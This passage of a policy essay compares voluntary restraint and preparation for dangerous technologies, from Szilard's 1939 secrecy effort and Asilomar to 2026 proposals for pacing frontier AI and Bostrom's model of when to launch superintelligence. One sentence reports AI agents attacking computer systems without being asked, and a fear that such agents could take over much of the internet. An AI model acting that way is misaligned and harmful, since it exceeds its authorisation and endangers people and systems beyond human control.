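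Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their evidence before deciding. If they can't talk, each can require a larger apparent benefit before acting, since the most optimistic group has probably overestimated the benefit. Or they can defer to a vote, a law or an established custom while still disagreeing with it.

The main objection is that, historically, many people who acted against the views of their peers did good. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, giving the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to defend unilateral action.

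I'd expect the objection to matter less when nobody can reverse a mistake.

In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting. Many others could have done so and had not, but the descendants of his rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Nobody could undo the release, whereas critics of Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers could answer it in public.

### Szilard and the fission results, 1939

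In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to organise restraint among a handful of laboratories. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Szilard had thought since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he saw that a chain reaction would follow if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms.

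Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that American physicists might propose a halt to publication, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

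The Columbia physicists found the same thing independently in March. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a more careful scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date would show who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

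Several leading British physicists backed the plan, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted the plan could work. Joliot refused, and the agreement collapsed within weeks.

Joliot's team had several reasons for rejecting the pact. Joliot believed in open science, and his group needed a reputation for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The team also doubted that private copies could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. Above all, it found it hard to believe that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact which, as far as it knew, only two refugees were promoting. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, gives a simpler explanation: the team refused because *Physical Review* had published an American letter submitted before everyone had joined the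 agreement. That letter would have confirmed the French team's doubts, so both accounts may be right.

Weart finds that only the Columbia group was doing an experiment similar to the French one, though the French thought that physicists everywhere were working on the same question. Restraint by these two laboratories would have kept the crucial measurement out of print for a while, but the French mistakenly believed that others would publish anyway, and that belief contributed to their decision to publish.

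According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, Joliot's publication prompted several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

A second attempt worked much better. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. Editors sent the committee any paper they were unsure about, and its members advised whether to print it. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful and stresses that it was purely voluntary. It was still nominally in effect in June 1945.

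By then Europe was at war, which made the danger easier to believe in. Editors saw each paper before it became public, so a scientist could not easily publish sensitive results by accident or in a hurry. The committee needed only American journals to cooperate. Most of the physicists also soon joined secret war work, where official secrecy took over much of the role of voluntary restraint.

### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

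Biologists made a similar attempt in mid-1974, soon after learning to join DNA from different organisms. A group of American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University feared that some combinations might create dangerous bacteria, such as strains resistant to antibiotics. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until scientists could discuss the hazards.

The pause held for about seven months, until the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, where scientists agreed on conditions for resuming most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Bostrom and colleagues treat the episode as a model for avoiding the unilateralist's curse, because the people able to do the experiments left the decision to a joint meeting.

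The pause was relatively easy for biologists to keep. It covered only some experiments and was meant to last only until the conference. Relatively few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many relied on the same public funders, so a scientist who broke the pause risked offending the people who decided on future grants. These conditions explain why the pause held, but they also limit what it proves. Nobody knows whether biologists would have held back for ten years, or whether companies would have done so once they could sell drugs made with the technique.

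The Asilomar agreement on recombinant DNA research became partly mandatory in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health turned the conference's approach into guidelines that the laboratories it funded had to follow. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which mostly complied by choice. The agency relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

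The norm against heritable genome editing shows what can happen when restraint depends on a larger group. Heritable editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person's children can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus.

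In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The norm had lasted just under three years. Other scientists condemned him, partly because doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection.

He Jiankui said he was proud of the work, so he may have sincerely misjudged its value, as in the unilateralist's curse, though he also stood to become famous. Gene-editing tools were cheap and widely available. If 300 laboratories could have done the same and each had an independent 1% chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one would was about 95%. Because he worked in secret, other scientists could not object in time.

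China already had guidelines against implanting gene-edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later amended its criminal law to cover the implantation of such embryos directly. No other team reported the birth of a gene-edited baby in the years after He's announcement. This suggests that the norm survived, with the threat of prison now supporting it in China.

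The call not to create mirror bacteria came much earlier in the technology's development. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

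In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror cells could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to try to make one and funders not to pay for it. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves, so abstaining meant giving up a goal they had pursued.

The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so the two years since their call have hardly tested it, because nobody can yet defy it by making the bacteria. Deciding where to stop will be harder. Chemists want mirror-image molecules for medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some tools for making them would also be steps towards a mirror cell. Researchers who agree not to make a mirror cell may still disagree about these steps. But the scientists raised the problem while few people had careers or companies that depended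 on the outcome. Szilard also tried to do this, and Amodei's critics say the AI industry has failed to.

### Amodei's January essay

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes the coming of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In the closing part of the essay, he calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", and says its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor.

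He gives two reasons. The first is that if one company refuses, others will build it "nearly as fast". This is the replaceability claim behind the "better us than them" case. The second is that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the rewards are enormous and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt.

Amodei's forecast is conditional, since it depends partly on the lack of enforcement. He also left room for a "slight moderation", in which democracies could deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would handle the race among companies within democracies.

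Earlier in the essay he rejects the idea that AI will inevitably destroy humanity as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He doesn't consider whether the belief that nobody can slow AI might also be self-fulfilling, although he names the lack of enforcement as one of the obstacles.

### The July letter and the September essay

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI helped shape the wording, and Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

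Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which only a penalty could stop it. But the employees asked for a way to slow down together, which fits a trust dilemma just as well. In a trust dilemma, a reliable way to check on rivals might be enough. However, few of the signatories run companies, and company leaders may have different preferences.

Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They argue that it is unclear how much automated AI research would speed up progress or how dangerous that would be, and they are not certain that slowing down would be worth its drawbacks. But they warn that without preparation now, their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible later. They want the government to develop ways to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other, and to set thresholds beyond which companies would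 move resources away from the riskiest research.

Amodei changed his position in September, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

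He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
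- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Under pacing, as he describes it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

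Amodei's September essay conflicts with his January one on how much of a slowdown is possible. In January he did not see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop. In September he still doubted they would cooperate, but he no longer took this as a reason against a substantial slowdown among democracies. Both the evidence of danger and his estimate of what his rivals might accept had changed.

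### How rivals and governments responded

The heads of three rival companies responded to Amodei's essay within days. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work.

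These replies committed the companies to different things. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman adopted only the first step and that Musk did not endorse any specific policy. xAI had raised $20 billion to accelerate its AI development, and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a possible public offering. Investors in both companies presumably expected rapid growth.

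President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The proposal combined international coordination with tight export controls on chips, so a Chinese reader could understandably see it as a plan to keep the US ahead.

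The two governments did take smaller steps. Amodei reports that the White House agreed with China on steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites an earlier precedent, a November 2024 agreement between the United States and China not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither country seems to have wanted to use AI this way, so keeping the agreement required little sacrifice.

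Both governments also restrict AI when they see a threat to themselves. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how American officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release, while China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Each fears that the other will use its models for attacks. So they can restrain their own companies, but so far they have mostly restricted who may use a model rather than how fast companies build the next one.

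### From pledges to inspectors

In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

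The limits on publication already matter. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, close to Szilard's, but the redactions mean that rivals cannot check this evidence and have to trust METR.

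Inspectors can also find that a company is moving quickly but have no power to slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei outlines legislation that would go further, based on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without adequate human control, and a wider pacing of the frontier. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

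He still rejects a complete pause, but he concedes in the outline that voluntary commitments will not be enough. Some forms of coordination among companies also need government support because, as he wrote in September, they are legally challenging. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, even for safety reasons.

### The case that firms' pauses cannot change states

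Many people who study national security think that even a complete agreement among companies would not address the main problem. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that "voluntary industry pauses" cannot change this. Wang co-wrote the paper more than a year before his posts questioning inevitability.

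Some expect states to restrain each other through threats. If one country seemed close to dominance, its rivals could sabotage its data centres, and fear of this might stop any country from trying. Such restraint would not be voluntary, but like an agreement, it would require each government to know what its rivals are building. A mistaken suspicion could lead to an attack.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects to AI arms control agreements themselves. It argues that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while China's government would make sure its own people ignored it. It compares this with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. It also argues that China favours AI arms control because China is behind and would cheat.

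Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, draws almost the opposite lesson from China's position. He thinks China will reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use threats to get a mutual one. China may well want limits on American AI and also refuse limits that lock in an American lead. Cheating is a danger in either case, but it is a reason to insist on inspection before relying on an agreement.

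A country's lead limits how much time it can gain by slowing down alone. Suppose American companies would take 12 months to reach a dangerous capability at full speed, and Chinese companies would take 18. If only the Americans slow down, they gain at most six months before the Chinese get there first. If the Chinese also halve their speed, they need 36 months, and the Americans can gain up to two years. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for therefore requires either a long lead or a rival that slows down too. This example assumes that Chinese companies learn nothing from American ones. If they copy American methods, an American slowdown would slow them as well, and the gain would be larger.

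### How a state could make restraint credible

Even a sincere government has to convince its rivals that it will keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first to prevent it. This kind of restraint means not exploiting an advantage, rather than not building the technology, but governments face much the same difficulty in being believed.

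Patell and Guest compare several kinds of costly signal. A public promise constrains a government because breaking it damages the government's reputation, but a country that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation. Spending money now to show good intentions works even less well. An aggressive country would pay the same amount to avoid an attack, so the payment does not distinguish it from a peaceful one.

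A more promising method is for a state to put up something it gets back only if it keeps its commitment, such as assets held in escrow. The assets would have to be worth more than the gain from breaking the commitment, and that gain may be enormous. Governments also change, so a rival may trust today's leaders but fear their successors.

The surest way to make restraint hold would be to remove the option to break it, for example by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can do this yet. Rivals would have to verify that every known system had the safeguard and that no secret system lacked it. An agreement to slow down AI would require the same two checks.

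Reassurance seems more likely to work when rivals are uncertain, as real governments are. A rival has reason to fear the United States only if dominance is possible, the United States will achieve it, and it would then abuse it. Suppose a rival is certain of the first two and thinks the third is 40% likely. Reassurance that halves this last probability still leaves a 20% danger. If the rival instead thinks dominance has a 30% chance of being possible and the United States a 50% chance of achieving it if so, the danger starts at 6% and the same reassurance lowers it to 3%. If the rival would attack whenever the danger exceeded 5%, reassurance would prevent an attack only in the second case.

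Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure would be enough and that governments should combine several, while continuing diplomacy to show that their intentions have not changed. One advantage of a slowdown in AI is that a country would not immediately become dominant by breaking its promise. If inspectors noticed early, its rivals could resume their own work, so the threat of losing the agreement would still deter cheating.

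### The conditions and the role of law

The cases differ in how many people had to hold back, whether others could see a breach, and what restraint cost.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Could others see a breach in time? | What restraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Two leading groups and a few others | No, only once a paper was in print | Priority and funding, with no end date |
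| Fission papers, from 1940 | Authors and editors of American journals | Yes, editors saw papers first | Delayed credit |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A fairly small number of laboratories | Partly | A few months' delay |
| Heritable genome editing | Any capable laboratory or clinic | No | Little for most, fame for the first |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Nobody can make them yet | Probably, while the work needs large projects | Little so far |
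| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies in two main countries | Only with inspectors | Revenue and possibly military power |

Restraint lasted when few people had to agree, when someone could detect a breach before it did damage, and when the sacrifice was small or temporary. Participants also had to believe that the others would comply. In 1939 a small group was not enough, because the French did not believe in the pact. In 2018 nearly everyone complied, but the group was so large that one exception was likely.

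Frontier AI has few developers, but it fails the other conditions for voluntary restraint without outside help. Inspectors could make a breach visible, but holding back requires a large sacrifice that may last for years. The cases give little reason to think that goodwill alone could sustain it. The countries in Maas's survey that gave up nuclear weapons also had alliances, inspections and sanctions to keep them to that decision.

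Law played a different role in each case. Funding conditions kept the Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA in force after the scientists' shared alarm had faded. China used criminal law to fill a gap after one scientist ignored the norm on genome editing. AI companies may need a law before they can even agree to slow down, because of competition rules. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. A statute could set one and apply it even to companies that never volunteered.

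According to the same article, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%. An American law could therefore bind most of the industry at once, and American companies would no longer face the penalty that the July signatories feared for slowing down alone. But the law would not bind China, so unless the two governments found a way to inspect each other, American companies could go slowly only while their lead lasted.

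## Preparation and restraint compared

Governments that cannot yet check on each other have to decide how much to rely on restraint and how much to spend on preparation. Two American technologists argued about a version of this choice in 2000, and much of the later debate repeats their arguments.

### Joy and Kurzweil

The argument began with Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which aims to build machines atom by atom. He thought these would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because they would require knowledge instead of rare materials and large facilities, so a small group could misuse them. Engineered organisms and tiny robots might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

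Joy rejected the idea of building defences. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would protect the living world like an immune system. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that nobody could build adequate defences in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

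Self-replication does make an imperfect defence much less useful. A shield that stops 99 of every 100 missiles prevents 99% of the explosions, but if a single treatment kills 99% of a population of organisms that doubles every day, the population recovers in about a week. A defence that keeps killing more than half of the organisms each day, however, will eventually wipe them out. Joy therefore needed to show that no defence could work faster than the danger spreads, which he asserted more than he argued for.

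His model for relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The United States had realised the weapons would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily. This is a good reason for one country to hold back even if its rivals don't, but weaker evidence that everyone will comply. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and ran a large secret programme anyway.

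The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against sceptics, but he opposed giving up whole fields. He argued that cancer patients would lose treatments and that countries that abstained would ruin their economies. He saw nanotechnology as the inevitable result of a long trend towards smaller devices, which many separate projects were pursuing. A ban, he argued, would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

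Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, together with regulation, surveillance and defensive technology. His examples included a proposed guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and a design in which self-replicating machines must fetch their replication instructions from a secure central server, which could deny the request.

He offered the computer virus as a test case for defence. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that the damage was less than a tenth of 1% of the networks' benefits. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that people would respond far more intensely to something lethal. This may be true, but he doesn't mention that computer users can restore their files from a backup. That has let them learn from thousands of failures, whereas nobody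 can bring back the people killed by an engineered plague.

By 2003 Kurzweil was making the point more bluntly. *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (Kurzweil Library, 2003) quotes him as saying that the technologies "cannot be stopped" and that pursuing broad relinquishment would only distract people from building defences. His case for preparation therefore rests on a claim of inevitability. Joy had claimed that defence cannot work, so each man supported his own remedy by flatly asserting that the other's would fail.

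Their forecasts have had mixed results. Joy expected a breakthrough within about 20 years that would make molecular assemblers possible, but it has not come. He also thought computers powerful enough for human-level machine intelligence were likely by 2030, which seems much more plausible now than it did to many of his readers.

### What each response needs and how it fails

A city can usually start preparing whatever its neighbours do, but giving up a whole field requires the agreement of everyone able to work in it. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the futurist Max More told Joy that six billion people, many of whom badly needed the benefits, would not go along with his plan, and that enforcing it coercively would be a "frightening dystopia". Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale, covering private companies and computer networks.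 Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice. Joy himself expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

Narrow limits require people to give up less, but they can be harder to enforce. Joy observed that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes more like permitted work. If a government banned all nanotechnology, any nanotechnology laboratory would be a breach. Kurzweil favoured a narrower guideline against machines that could replicate outdoors, so an inspector would have to examine each design. The same difficulty arises when chemists make mirror-image molecules but agree not to make mirror bacteria.

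Restraint also requires someone to decide which technologies to give up, and the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his remark that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance, although Joy wanted them to make such judgements in advance. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to Kurzweil, who has to judge in advance which technologies are defensive.

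Partial preparation often still helps. A hospital with half the ventilators it needs can save many patients. Restraint can also fail only partly, as when one more country acquires nuclear weapons, but if the product copies itself, a single breach could cause most of the harm that restraint was meant to prevent. A failed ban could also leave people worse off than no ban. If open research stops while secret research continues, defenders know less about what they will face. Governments that restrict a technology therefore have a reason to keep funding defences against it.

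Restraint and preparation burden different people. Restraint hurts developers, investors, and people the technology would have helped, such as patients who never learn that a cure was possible. Taxpayers usually pay for preparation, and people exposed to the technology suffer whatever harm remains. A developer who argues for preparation instead of restraint is therefore often asking other people to pay for managing its product's risks and to suffer the remaining harm.

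Governments can lift a ban, but they cannot make people forget how to build something. "Once they are out, they are out," Joy wrote of dangerous ideas. Restraint is therefore the more reversible choice, as Henry Smyth said of the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But if a ban delays a cure, no later decision can bring back the people who die waiting for it. Some kinds of preparation are easier to reverse than others. A town can use its stored food for another emergency, while the results of research on a dangerous technology are as hard to withdraw as the technology itself.

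### Four options in numbers

The earlier break-even example for preparation also extends to restraint. The technology would still do 100 units of harm to an unprepared society and 60 to a prepared one, and preparing costs 5. Suppose also that restraint costs 10 and that the technology has a 90% chance of arriving if nobody holds back. Each option's expected total is the chance of arrival times the harm, plus what the society spends.

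| Option | Restraint lowers the chance to 85% | Restraint lowers the chance to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 90 |
| Preparation only | 59 | 59 |
| Restraint only | 95 | 40 |
| Both | 66 | 33 |

If restraint lowers the chance only to 85%, preparation alone is the best option, and restraint alone is worse than doing nothing. If restraint lowers the chance to 30%, doing both is best, and restraint alone is better than preparation alone.

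If a society is already preparing, each percentage-point cut in the chance of arrival prevents 0.6 units of expected harm. Restraint costs 10 units, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by more than 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 points. In an unprepared society, each point prevents 1 unit, so the cut need only exceed 10 points. Good preparation thus makes restraint somewhat less valuable, even without any moral hazard. Restraint likewise makes preparation less valuable, because preparing saves 40 units only if the technology arrives. It is worth its cost of 5 units only while the chance of arrival is above 12.5%.

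Joy and Kurzweil would each change one number in this table. If Joy is right that no defence would work, a prepared society still suffers the full 100 units, so preparation is a waste and restraint needs to cut the chance by only 10 points. If Kurzweil is right that nobody can stop the technology, the chance stays at 90% and restraint wastes 10 units. The choice therefore depends largely on how much restraint lowers the chance. People who call the technology inevitable are claiming that restraint has no effect, generally without having measured it.

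Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes a recent version of the argument, in which a pause in training the most advanced AI, even if feasible, would have little hope of lasting because the United States and China fear falling behind each other. That may be a good forecast, but it leaves open how much a pause would lower the chance of a dangerous system. With the figures above, restraint would be a mistake if it lowered that chance from 90% to 85%, but worthwhile if it lowered it to 70%.

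A society can also have good reason to try restraint even if it thinks restraint will probably fail. Suppose it is already preparing and thinks restraint will lower the chance either to 85%, which would leave it 7 units worse off, or to 30%, which would leave it 26 units better off. Restraint is worth trying if the second outcome has more than a 7 in 33 chance, or about 21%. The case for trying is stronger if the society can notice early that restraint is failing and abandon it.

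### Restraint as time for preparation

In the table, preparation is equally effective whenever the technology arrives, but defenders can usually do more with more time. Suppose restraint gives them enough time to cut the harm to a prepared society from 60 units to 40. If restraint also lowers the chance of arrival to 30%, the expected total for doing both falls from 33 to 27. If restraint lowers the chance only to 85%, the total for both falls from 66 to 49, which beats preparation alone.

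A delay can be worthwhile even if it does not change the chance that the technology arrives. If that chance is still 90%, but the extra time reduces the harm to a prepared society from 60 to 40, combining preparation and restraint gives 0.9 × 40 + 15 = 51, compared with 59 for preparation alone. The delay is worthwhile as long as the extra time reduces that harm to below about 49. A person can therefore accept that a technology is nearly certain to arrive eventually and still support slowing it down.

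The gain from delay depends on people using the time to prepare. Biologists used the seven months of the recombinant DNA pause to agree on containment rules. If a government delays a technology and no one works on protection, it has given up 10 units only to postpone the same harm. Delay is also worth less if no one can study the danger until the technology exists.

### What the totals leave out

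The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it ignores how they are distributed. A total of 33 might mean a small loss for everyone or the ruin of one town near a laboratory. People in that town might have a right not to face the risk without their agreement, whatever the total. Restraint can also violate rights. An inspector who reads a company's private messages intrudes on its staff, and counting that intrusion as 10 units doesn't settle whether the government may do it.

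The table also does not distinguish harm one does from harm one fails to prevent. It gives a manufacturer of dangerous fireworks and the town next door the same figures, although only the manufacturer has a duty to stop selling the fireworks.

Preparation cannot soften some catastrophes. If a technology killed everyone, hospitals would have nobody to treat and the compensation fund would have nobody to pay. If the harm were 10,000 units with or without preparation, and the burden of restraint were still 10, restraint would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of arrival by more than a tenth of a percentage point. With stakes that large, almost any effort at restraint looks justified, including the coercion that alarmed More. Small errors in estimating the chance can then reverse the result, so the calculation gives little guidance when people most want it.

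### Lives lost by waiting

A flat loss of 10 units also doesn't show what people would go without. Joy accepted that genetic engineering might cure many diseases and that rice with added vitamin A was probably good. If a technology would save lives, some people will die because of the delay, and a fair comparison has to count those deaths.

Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about superintelligence, makes this case for it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure nearly all diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

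He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Suppose launching has a probability x of killing everyone. Launching then raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence extended average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

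A more realistic choice is when to launch. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk makes up for the yearly deaths. The first four columns below come from his results, and the last follows from his formula.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% | Risk at which to launch |
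|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

These are relative cuts, so a 10% cut lowers a 20% risk to 18%. When safety research is slow, launching is the better choice in the model even at a very high risk of killing everyone, because waiting does little to reduce that risk and people keep dying in the meantime.

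Bostrom's formula makes short delays look more harmful than they are because it converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The current rate is lower because most people are far from old age. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Using 0.75% in the formula lowers the launch point from 19% to about 6% for research that cuts the risk by 10% a year. The higher rate would matter more for a wait of several decades, as people alive today grow old.

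Other assumptions matter as much. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. He asks readers of an online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, not to fixate on the numbers, and says the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. When he models this pattern, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. If he is right, a year of restraint late in development is worth much more than a year at the start. But competition may be fiercest at that point, and he estimates the leading company's lead at only a few months.

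### Whose interests count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly just the length and quality of their own lives. Many people also care about their descendants and humanity's survival. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence.

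The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient accepts the risk of his own operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone, including healthy children. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, similarly write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. A supporter of Bostrom could answer that nobody has asked these patients whether they accept the delay either. That is a good reason to ask them, but it doesn't show that a company may decide for them.

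Counting future people changes the answer drastically. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighed the risk of launching against other threats to humanity and found that a risk of a few percent, far below 97%, might be rational to take.

In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people, but he thought it worth knowing what such a view implies. Häggström calls this a way of avoiding responsibility, since policymakers may remember the conclusion and forget the condition. His worry about how people will use the paper is fair, but it does not refute the paper's central point. Even someone who gives future generations great weight must count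 the people who die during a delay.

The critics' better reply is that the loss is that large only if the cures require superintelligence. One commenter asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary biotechnology would extend lives within a few decades. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, and suggested that weaker AI might speed up that progress. A government could fund longevity research while restricting the most dangerous systems, which is close to Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment.

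### When temporary limits become permanent

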